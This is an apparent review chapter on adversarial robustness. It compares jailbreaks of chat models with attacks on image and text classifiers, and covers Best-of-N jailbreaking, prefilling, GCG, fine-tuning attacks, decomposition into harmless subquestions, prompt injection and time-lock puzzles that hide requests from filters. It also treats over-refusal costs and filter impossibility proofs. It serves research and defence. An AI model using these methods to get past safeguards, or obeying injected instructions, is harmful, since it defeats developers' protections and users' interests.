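An attacker without access to a model's weights can also keep trying random variations of a request until one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) submitted each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times as text, and up to 7,200 times as an image or a recording, changing it randomly each time. For text, they scrambled and altered characters. For images, they wrote the request in a picture and varied its font, colour, size and position. For audio, they varied features such as speed, pitch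 and background noise. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any reply gave relevant harmful information.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Hughes and colleagues found that image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model they tested with both, the opposite of the pattern for gradient-based attacks. The difference in the number of attempts explains little of this, because the success rate of text attacks on GPT-4o was still 87% after 7,200 attempts. However, the methods differ, because these images contained readable requests with random changes, such as a different font, and nobody optimised their pixels. Such changes don't use the continuous input that gives PGD its advantage.

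In all three formats, success grew with the number of attempts N roughly as

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to each model and format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate with text was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A curve through these two points has b ≈ 0.28, so that each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the left-hand side, and it predicts 62% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 points.

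Best-of-N's success rate grows more slowly with repeated tries than it would if every request had the same chance of success on each try. Some requests are harder than others, and mostly the same ones are hard for different models. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted the inputs that had succeeded, those inputs produced harmful answers only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. An adversarial image for a classifier normally works every time, because the classifier gives the same answer to the same picture. Much of Best-of-N's success comes from random changes to the input combined with the randomness in how generators choose tokens. Resending the unaltered request 500 times worked far less often.

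### How much follows the input

When an attacker has the weights, most of the difference in robustness between undefended text generators and undefended classifiers comes from the kind of input they take. Attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255 reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to zero, and a picture altered within the same limit made LLaVA write the attacker's exact sentence in reply to 94% of user prompts. The attacker had to control about a dozen tokens in a row instead of one label, but this hardly protected the model. At 2/255 the attack on LLaVA failed, but each picture had to work across many prompts, which is harder than changing the label of one image.

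How much continuous input helps an attacker depends on the goal. In Bailey and colleagues' results, image attacks outperformed text attacks by about 85 percentage points at forcing an exact sentence, but by only ten at jailbreaking, and a better text search than GCG could close that smaller gap. Continuous input therefore makes attacks easier and more precise, but it isn't necessary for jailbreaking a model that has had only ordinary safety training.

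The text generator matters more in attacks by outsiders. Because its output is sampled at random, repeating a failed attack gives them a new chance of success, which it wouldn't against a classifier with fixed outputs. Image jailbreaks transfer poorly between models, which helps defenders, but the evidence suggests this is due to the adapter between the image and the language model rather than to text generation. Image jailbreaks may transfer more easily if developers adopt more similar adapters or train models with more similar internal vectors.

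## Producing a sequence instead of choosing a label

The vision-language models that were so easily fooled by altered pictures had no special defence, whereas the optimistic case for text generators assumes one. An image classifier makes a single decision, and an attacker succeeds by changing it, but a generator that writes a 200-token answer makes 200 decisions in a row. Zou and colleagues argue that the attacker has to influence every one of them, so the defender has a chance to stop the answer at each step.

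### The chance of reaching the end

Let rₜ be the probability that the model switches to a refusal at token t, given that it has not done so already. A harmful answer of T tokens then runs to its end with probability

$$\Pr[\text{complete harmful answer}] = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-r_t)$$

Suppose r, the chance that the generator corrects itself, is 2% at every token. Only 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, of 200-token answers would reach the end without a correction. A classifier with a single 2% chance of correcting itself would fail 98% of the time.

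Even with these made-up numbers, the protection depends on the answer's length. An answer of 50 tokens would survive 36% of the time, and one of ten tokens 82%. A prompt injection that aims to produce one short command may need only ten tokens. The attacker can also try again, and 200 independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation assumes that r stays at 2% regardless of the prompt and what the model has already written. A model that refused with probability 98.2% at the first token and never afterwards would also complete 1.8% of harmful answers in response to plain requests, but an attacker who could force the first token would get the whole answer every time.

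The chance of recovery may also vary between prompts. If half of an attacker's prompts leave no chance of recovery and the other half leave a 4% chance per token, the average at the first token is still 2%, yet half of the prompts succeed. Attackers search for the prompts that leave no chance of recovery. Since the prompt influences every token of the answer, one prompt can lower the chance of recovery at all 200 steps.

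### Where safety training acts

Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that once a model began a harmful reply, it continued "without any additional adversarial control". They therefore tried to force only one to three tokens of toxic text. This also reduced the computation needed for the search, because scoring a fixed opening takes one pass through the model, while checking a long answer for any toxic content takes one pass per token. The GCG attack relies on the same tendency to continue when it tries to elicit a compliant first sentence.

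Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this weakness to safety training itself. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, then compared each chat model with its base model, the version before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse. They measured the difference at position k of the answer by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

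$$D_k = \sum_{v \in V} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here x is the request, the term with the subscript "<k" is the part of the answer before position k, and each π gives one model's probability for the next token v. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, it was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

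The first few tokens of a refusal are almost enough to make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who open with such words don't go on to help.

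Ordinary training also does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model has produced, and these almost never begin harmfully once the model has learned to refuse.

An attacker can exploit this with prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the model's answer for it. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it. Llama-2-7B-Chat completed 42.1% of harmful requests when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% when forty were. The newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse in Zou and colleagues' tests, which used different requests. Prefilling raised its rate of harmful answers from 12.4% to 84.9%.

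Fine-tuning attacks, in which the attacker retrains the model on harmful examples, provide further evidence. With 100 examples, six training steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues then repeated the attack with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The penalty reduced the full attack's rate of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6%. Protecting these few positions preserved most of the model's refusals, as one would expect if safety training had acted mainly there.

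### Training a model to recover

If the problem is that r falls to almost nothing after the opening, a defender can try to raise it there. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the cases, the model saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to continue with the refusal, and in the other half it had to refuse from the start. They mixed in harmless requests, with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

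| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from its original paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The large drop for prefilling is the least surprising result, because the new examples imitate that attack almost exactly. The GCG results are more informative. If GCG suffixes only forced a compliant opening, the retrained model should recover about as often as it does from a prefilled one, and GCG would succeed on less than 5% of requests. It succeeded on 18.4%, which suggests that some suffixes also make recovery less likely later in the answer. The simple product formula omits this dependence on the prompt. An attacker who knew about the defence could also optimise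 for a longer stretch of the harmful answer, not just its opening. The retrained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from another kind of training. It compares direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with a new method that presents the training pairs in stages. On three models, the staged method suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as the baseline did. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the baseline, and the models withstood prefilling better. The baseline's 3.3 also shows that ordinary safety training has some effect deep in an answer, so its "shallowness" is a matter of degree.

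A longer answer may also help a defender. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then reading the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they grew longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer, which may be why a model can continue a harmful answer even though its internal state contains the information needed to stop. If a defender can use this signal, r could rise with length instead of falling.

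Zou and colleagues' defence, circuit-breaker training, cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 84.9% to 3.3%. Defenders can therefore take advantage of the many steps of generation, but ordinary refusal training mostly fails to do so.

### Classifiers that model the image

The word "generative" has a second meaning in machine learning, and evidence about it sometimes gets mixed up with the argument about sequences. A generative classifier outputs a single label like any other classifier. It differs in how it chooses the label, because it models what images of each class look like and asks which class best explains the image. By Bayes' rule,

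$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{c} p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}$$

where p(x | y) is the probability of the image x among images with label y. An ordinary classifier can rely on any cue that separates the labels, including a faint texture that an attacker can reverse. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, which ought to make it harder to fool.

A method called analysis by synthesis worked on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate image model for each digit. To classify a picture, their method searches each model for the closest picture it can produce and, roughly, picks the digit with the best match.

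The method limits what a small change can do. Suppose that the best "3" lies at distance 2 from a picture and the best "8" at distance 5, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. An attacker who moves the picture by 1 can raise the first distance to at most 3 and lower the second to no less than 4. To change the label, the attacker has to move the picture by at least 1.5. (The real method adds a term for how typical each match is of its digit.)

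Against attacks limited to a distance of 1.5, the analysis-by-synthesis classifier kept 80% accuracy, compared with 35% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit used in the adversarial training, the classifier's accuracy was 8% and the adversarially trained network's was 88%. A version of the classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white reached 77%. Rounding helps on MNIST because nearly all of its pixels are already black or white. On CIFAR-10, a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

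Better image models did not at first solve this problem. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested a stronger generative classifier that also rejected improbable images. One attack that had to avoid rejection failed on every MNIST image but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with only small changes. They also proved that a model can match the true distribution of images almost perfectly and still fail to detect adversarial examples near about half of its inputs.

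Part of their explanation is that encoding a CIFAR-10 picture takes roughly 10,000 bits, while its label carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model that learns to assign high probability to real pictures therefore gains almost nothing by getting the label right. Fetaya and colleagues' models assigned a higher probability to a blend of two CIFAR-10 pictures than to either original.

In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) fixed that last flaw by using a newer kind of image model, related to today's image generators. Their classifier labelled 95.04% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and gave blends a lower probability, as it should. Under PGD at 8/255, its accuracy on a sample of 216 pictures was 0.00%. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that distance between pixel values is a sensible measure of similarity for digits but a poor one for photographs.

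### Diffusion models as classifiers

The best results for generative classifiers come from diffusion models, image generators that learn to predict the noise in a noisy picture. To turn one into a classifier, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add random noise η to the input and have the model predict that noise once for each label. In its simplest form, the classifier then picks the label with the smallest average error:

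$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\eta,t}\left[\,\|\eta_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \eta\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where xₜ is the picture with noise of level t, and the term with the subscript θ is the model's prediction. This classifier kept 35.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any adversarial training. Chen and colleagues calculate that an ideal diffusion model would reach 100%, but their ideal model has learned the test pictures as well as the training pictures, so it only has to match each attacked picture to its original.

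They then added a step before classification that moves the input by up to 8/255 towards images to which the diffusion model assigns a higher probability. This raised robust accuracy to 75.67%.

| Generative classifier | Test set and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by synthesis (Schott and colleagues) | MNIST, distance 1.5 | 99.0% | 80% |
| Analysis by synthesis (Schott and colleagues) | MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 99.0% | 8% |
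| Score-based (Zimmermann and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Diffusion (Chen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 35.9% |
| Diffusion with the extra step (Chen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.9% | 75.7% |

The 75.67% score is about two points above the 73.7% of the best adversarially trained network, which is within the margin of error of nearly four points for a test on 512 pictures. Most of the score also doesn't come from generative classification, since an ordinary classifier with the same extra step in front of it scored 71.68%.

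Defences that clean up the input in this way have a poor record. Chen and colleagues themselves cut the robust accuracy of an earlier one, DiffPure, from 71.29% to 44.53%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that such defences rely heavily on randomness. When the attacker and the defence used the same random numbers, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. An attacker couldn't normally know these numbers in advance, but the test shows that much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

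Chen and colleagues present evidence that their method is different. Its gradients vary little from run to run, and an attack using exact gradients was only slightly stronger than one using BPDA's approximation, reducing accuracy to 69.53% rather than 69.92%. But they had enough memory to compute exact gradients only for a version with one clean-up step, while the headline figure is for a version with five. RobustBench's ban on optimisation loops would also keep the method off its leaderboard.

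*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer support with a proof. Its method, in which a diffusion classifier votes over many noisy copies of each picture, certified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures against any change up to a distance of 0.5. That is about six points more than the previous record, which used a diffusion model only to remove noise before an ordinary classifier. At a distance of 0.75, the method certified 54.5%. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 covers a distance of 1.74, so these certificates don't confirm the 75.67%.

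Classifiers that model the image therefore seem to gain some genuine robustness, though how much is uncertain. Chatbots don't gain this advantage just by generating text, because they predict a response from a prompt and don't compare how probable the prompt would be under each possible verdict.

### One score for a text

Text classifiers take tokens as input, like text generators, but output a single decision, like image classifiers. Attacks on them are older than jailbreaks. HotFlip, from 2018, uses gradients to choose token swaps that change a classifier's label, and GCG applies the same idea to generators. Other attacks on classifiers replace words with synonyms or with words that fit the context.

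*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that are closely related to text classifiers but output a number. A retriever scores how well each passage in a large collection matches a search query, and a reranker processes the query and the best passages together to put the passages in order. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, often to train the chatbot. Failure is easy to define for all three. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first, and an attack on a reward model succeeds if an answer that people rejected scores higher than the one they chose.

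The attacks edited the text in up to 512 steps, testing 256 variants at each step. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted as a success if the score rose. The table gives success rates for undefended models and for models trained against several attacks at once.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
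| Token swaps guided by gradients | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Swaps for plausible words | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

To reduce computation during training, Tamber and colleagues used texts with a single edit or insertion, along with small changes to the embeddings, instead of running a full search. The training slowed attacks more than it prevented them. For example, gradient-guided attacks on the reward model took an average of 272 steps instead of 94, counting failed searches as 512. With a lower step limit, many of those attacks would have failed and the model would have looked much more robust.

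As with image classifiers, robustness to one attack often failed to carry over to another. Training a reranker only on inserted text nearly eliminated its weakness to such insertions but raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%. Unlike adversarial training on images, the combined training did little or no harm to ordinary performance. The average score rose slightly for retrievers and rerankers and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models.

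These success rates aren't comparable with an image classifier's 0% at 8/255. Hundreds of edits can rewrite a short passage completely, and some edited passages may even have become relevant to the query. But the attacks on undefended retrievers needed only about 16 gradient-guided steps on average to rank an irrelevant passage above a collection of 8.8 million. Discrete input alone doesn't make a model robust. Attacks designed for guard models, which label messages as safe or unsafe, also succeed.

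### How much the output type explains

Attacks have succeeded less often against a chatbot than against a reward model, but generating text may not be the reason. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded in 95.3% of tests on a reward model that Tamber and colleagues built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GCG, which uses the same kind of swap, succeeded on 44.5% of requests to the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Zou and colleagues' tests. However, the chatbot is larger and had safety training, while the reward model had no defence. The reward model's attacker could also edit the whole text and see from the score whether each edit brought success closer.

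Prefilling helps separate the effect of a long output from these other differences. It succeeded on 84.9% of requests to the same chatbot, so GCG probably failed there mostly because the opening was hard to force. The hundreds of tokens that followed gave little protection until Zou and colleagues trained the model to use them. That training depends on a long output, so it has no counterpart in a classifier that outputs one label. It should help least against attacks that need only a few output tokens, such as a prompt injection that triggers a single command.

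## Forbidding some outputs instead of getting every answer right

A chatbot can switch to a refusal at many points in a long answer, while image classifiers normally can't refuse at all. Some researchers think this makes jailbreaks easier to prevent than adversarial attacks on classifiers. Rando and colleagues illustrate this view with a classifier that must label pictures of guacamole as guacamole but never give that label to a picture of a cat. A chatbot that must not explain how to build explosives only has to avoid a forbidden output, because that explanation is not the right answer to any prompt.

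In the notation used earlier, the classifier f and the text generator G have to satisfy

$$f(x+\delta) = y(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } \delta \in S, \qquad\qquad G(P) \notin F\ \text{ for all } P \in V^{*}$$

where y(x) is the correct label for the picture x. The correct label changes with the picture, so no fixed answer meets the first condition. A classifier that called every ImageNet picture guacamole would be impossible to manipulate, but it would be right about one time in a thousand. A fixed answer does meet the second condition, since nobody can jailbreak a model that refuses everything. The difficulty lies in meeting it with a model that people still want to use.

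Rando and colleagues reply that it is hard to check that a model never reveals a given piece of knowledge, because the model can express it in many ways and an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They also cite the adversarial-image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017.

### The price of a refusal

Harmful prompts are rare, so even a model that seldom refuses harmless prompts can make more mistaken refusals than correct ones. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses all the harmful prompts and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 prompts, it correctly refuses one and mistakenly refuses about 50, so only about 2% of its refusals are justified. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to cut the rate of mistaken refusals from 0.5% to 0.01%.

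Whether 50 needless refusals are too many depends on what they prevent. If answering a harmful prompt does damage H and a needless refusal does damage C, this policy is worthwhile when H is more than 50 times C. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but a rude joke probably doesn't. A developer can therefore justify being cautious about a few very dangerous subjects, especially if few harmless prompts involve related topics.

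Attackers increase the number of needless refusals by making harmful requests look harmless. A filter might score each prompt for danger and refuse any that score above 90. If jailbreaks reduce a harmful request's score to 75, the developer has to lower the threshold to catch it. If another 3% of harmless prompts score between 75 and 90, the number of needless refusals per harmful prompt rises from 50 to 350.

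Refusals can also make people less safe. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a filter which blocks permitted information may withhold a warning or a remedy that someone needed. A fair test of any defence, including circuit breakers, must count refusals of harmless requests as well as successful jailbreaks.

### Classifiers that may reject a picture

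Vision researchers have similarly tried using detectors, meaning classifiers that may reject a picture instead of labelling it. An attacker defeats a detector only by getting it to accept an altered picture and label it wrongly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that preventing this is only slightly easier than preventing every wrong answer, although it looks much easier.

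In the theorem, Tramèr uses a detector that withstands changes up to a distance ε to build a classifier that cannot reject inputs and is at least as robust against changes up to ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the input picture. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and reports that picture's label.

This works because the attacker moved the original picture by at most ε/2. The search area therefore includes the original, which the detector accepts, so the search always finds something. Everything in the search area is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original. Within that distance, the detector either rejects a picture or labels it correctly, so any picture the search finds has the right label. Error-correcting codes work the same way, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half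 as many.

Searching every nearby picture would take far too long, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published results are plausible. Training data seems to limit the robustness of current classifiers more than computing power does, so a detector's reported results deserve suspicion if they imply a classifier more robust than any known one, even a slow one.

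He examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

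Certified defences give a cleaner measure of the benefit of rejecting pictures, because their scores are proved. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier that Tramèr considered scored 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector scored 37% at 8/255. Rejecting pictures therefore raised the score at 8/255 by about four points, close to the 39% that the theory predicts.

The proof holds for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The number of single-token edits needed to turn one text into another is such a measure, so the theorem also applies to text classifiers when the attacker can make only a limited number of edits. If a spam filter that may decline to classify suspicious messages can withstand 20 edits, then there is also a slow filter that classifies every message and withstands ten.

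Tramèr's theorem doesn't refute the guacamole argument, because the theorem doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. The missing limit on the attacker is only part of the reason. The theorem also assumes that each attacked input started as a clean input with a right answer, which the constructed classifier recovers. A jailbreak usually starts as a plain harmful request, and the right answer to that is already a refusal. Refusing a jailbreak is therefore what the developer wants, whereas rejecting an altered picture of a cat avoids a mistake but leaves the cat unlabelled.

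### Harmful knowledge in harmless parts

The argument also assumes that whether an output is harmful depends only on that output. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called mosaic prompting that exploits this assumption. Someone who wants ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, can request each of its functions in a separate conversation. Each function has ordinary uses, so a filter that sees only one conversation can't tell what the user will build. The user does need to know how to combine the functions, and the smaller the pieces the model supplies, the less it helps.

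Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, automated the idea and measured how well it works. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, keeping only those a guard model flagged as unsafe. Small language models acted as the attackers. Each one broke a question into subquestions, sent them to a larger model, extracted the useful facts from the replies and then answered the original question. The guard model screened all of the larger model's inputs and outputs. For comparison, the same small models also used PAIR, a jailbreak method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt.

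They scored each attack by how much it helped the attacker find the correct answer:

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

where the two values of p are the probabilities that the attacker's model gave the correct answer before and after the attack. With natural logarithms, going from a one-in-four guess to 81% confidence scores about 0.95, and going from the same guess to 55% scores about 0.43.

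| Attacker's model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subquestions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama-8B, subquestions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama-8B, PAIR jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Subquestions leaked more information than jailbreaks in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could be due to chance. They also set off the guard model less often. Answering a multiple-choice question is still far from making a weapon, and the larger model may have supplied only facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

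The same approach works for tasks that an AI agent carries out. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a benchmark from 2026, splits 253 harmful tasks into an average of six steps each. It uses three guard models to check that each step looks harmless on its own.

Under the formula above, this does not count as a failure of robustness, because every reply is outside the forbidden set F, so even a perfectly robust model would be vulnerable. The developer could add the harmless parts to F, but the model would then refuse students and engineers who want the same facts. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues prove that limiting leakage always makes a model less useful. One of their defences randomly withholds answers. If a single answer could leak up to 1 unit and the developer allows 0.1, the model can answer only 10% of the time. If the same 0.1 has to cover ten independent questions, the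 model can answer only 1% of the time, and its usefulness to harmless users falls in the same proportion.

A related problem is that whether an output is harmful can depend on context. A nurse and a poisoner may use the same words to ask for the lethal dose of a common medicine. Only some content is harmful whoever asks for it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) cites obtaining instructions for weaponising a pathogen as an example of a goal that no context permits. The guacamole argument applies well to such cases, but much less well to the larger body of material that is dangerous only when given to someone who would misuse it.

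### Why prompt injection is different

A prompt injection need not ask for anything harmful in itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of the user or the application. The two can overlap, but an injection that makes a customer-service bot recommend a competitor produces no forbidden content.

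Whether an action is right depends on who asked for it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that deletes a file. The deletion is correct if the user asked the assistant to clean up a folder, but it is a security breach if the instruction came from a web page the assistant was reading. A filter that blocks all deletions prevents the attack but also makes the assistant useless for cleaning up.

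Blocking every instruction in a document doesn't work either, because a user may well ask the assistant to follow the steps in an email. Siu and colleagues list what a defence would need to know to get each case right: which text caused the action, where that text came from, whether its source has authority, whether the action serves the user's task, and whether information reaches only people allowed to see it. They describe these checks as ideals that may have no perfect implementation.

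An assistant facing a prompt injection is closer to an image classifier than to a chatbot facing a jailbreak, in that it still has to give the right response, which is to do the user's task as if the injected text were absent. If it refuses, the task isn't done, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work has succeeded.

| | Image classifier | Chatbot facing a jailbreak | Assistant facing an injection |
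|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an output wrong | It doesn't match the picture | Its content | It follows someone without authority |
| Right response to an attacked input | The original label | A refusal | The user's task |
| Who loses if the model refuses | Whoever needs the label | The attacker | The user |

Developers can recover some of the missing asymmetry by restricting what the assistant can do. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. An email assistant barred from writing to addresses outside the company can't leak messages to them, whatever the injected text says. The ban also blocks legitimate messages to customers, so the assistant again becomes less useful. Training the model to ignore injected instructions avoids that loss of usefulness but is less dependable, as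 the agents' complete success against Meta-SecAlign-70B showed.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several groups have tried to prove that no defence can fully prevent harmful outputs. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved one. A prompt s changes the balance between them according to Bayes' rule:

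$$\frac{\Pr[\text{bad} \mid s]}{\Pr[\text{good} \mid s]} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

where P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to the prompt. Suppose that α is one in a million and that each sentence of the prompt is ten times more probable under the bad component. After six sentences the two components are equally likely, and after eight the bad one has 99% of the weight. Making α a thousand times smaller would cost the attacker only three more sentences.

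The proof assumes that the model is such a mixture and that every further sentence keeps favouring the bad component. Neither assumption is certain to hold for a chatbot, since training can teach a model to refuse after the kind of prompt that should make the bad component dominate. The result also doesn't apply if training removes the bad behaviour completely, so that α is zero.

*Mission Impossible* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that harmful answers remain possible after safety training and that the attacker can shift the model's output probabilities towards them by a given amount. The second assumption is close to assuming that jailbreaks work. The paper also proposes a change to training that widens the range of safe answers. On one benchmark, this lowered the average attack success rate across eleven kinds of prompt from 42% to 37%.

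Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) report in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that harmful outputs became rarer as they gave filters more computation, but the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may be harmless text that contained those keywords.

Other proofs concern filters placed around the model. Amer and colleagues define an exact filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any text of any length, an exact filter exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text is forbidden. No algorithm can do this for the rule "no programs that would ever take a harmful action", because it could then also decide whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

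This limit is weaker than it sounds. Real models have a maximum output length, and for any such length an exact filter exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate for filters in ordinary use. It rules out only a filter that blocks every forbidden output and no permitted ones, so a developer can still block every forbidden output by also blocking some permitted ones.

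In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues prove a result that does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose the user can ask the model to write in any code, and the filter checks only the output and has no information about which code the user can read. Any harmless-looking text might then stand for a harmful one, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing. The proof doesn't cover filters that also check the prompt, since they can look for the request to use a code.

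*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. It proves that no such defence can make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. For example, prompts could be points on a line from 0 to 1, where each point's value is its danger and only values below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it can't jump suddenly at 0.5, it has to leave that point unchanged too, although it isn't safe.

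A refusal is such a jump, and Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover filters that reject prompts. The theorem also assumes that prompts form a connected space, like the points on a line, whereas real prompts consist of separate tokens. They prove a version for separate prompts, but it shows only that a defence which makes everything safe must send some different prompts to the same result, which a defence already does if it refuses two harmful requests in the same words.

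*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that does apply to filters that refuse. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which use cryptography to hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and comply with the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve it or tell that the prompt contains one.

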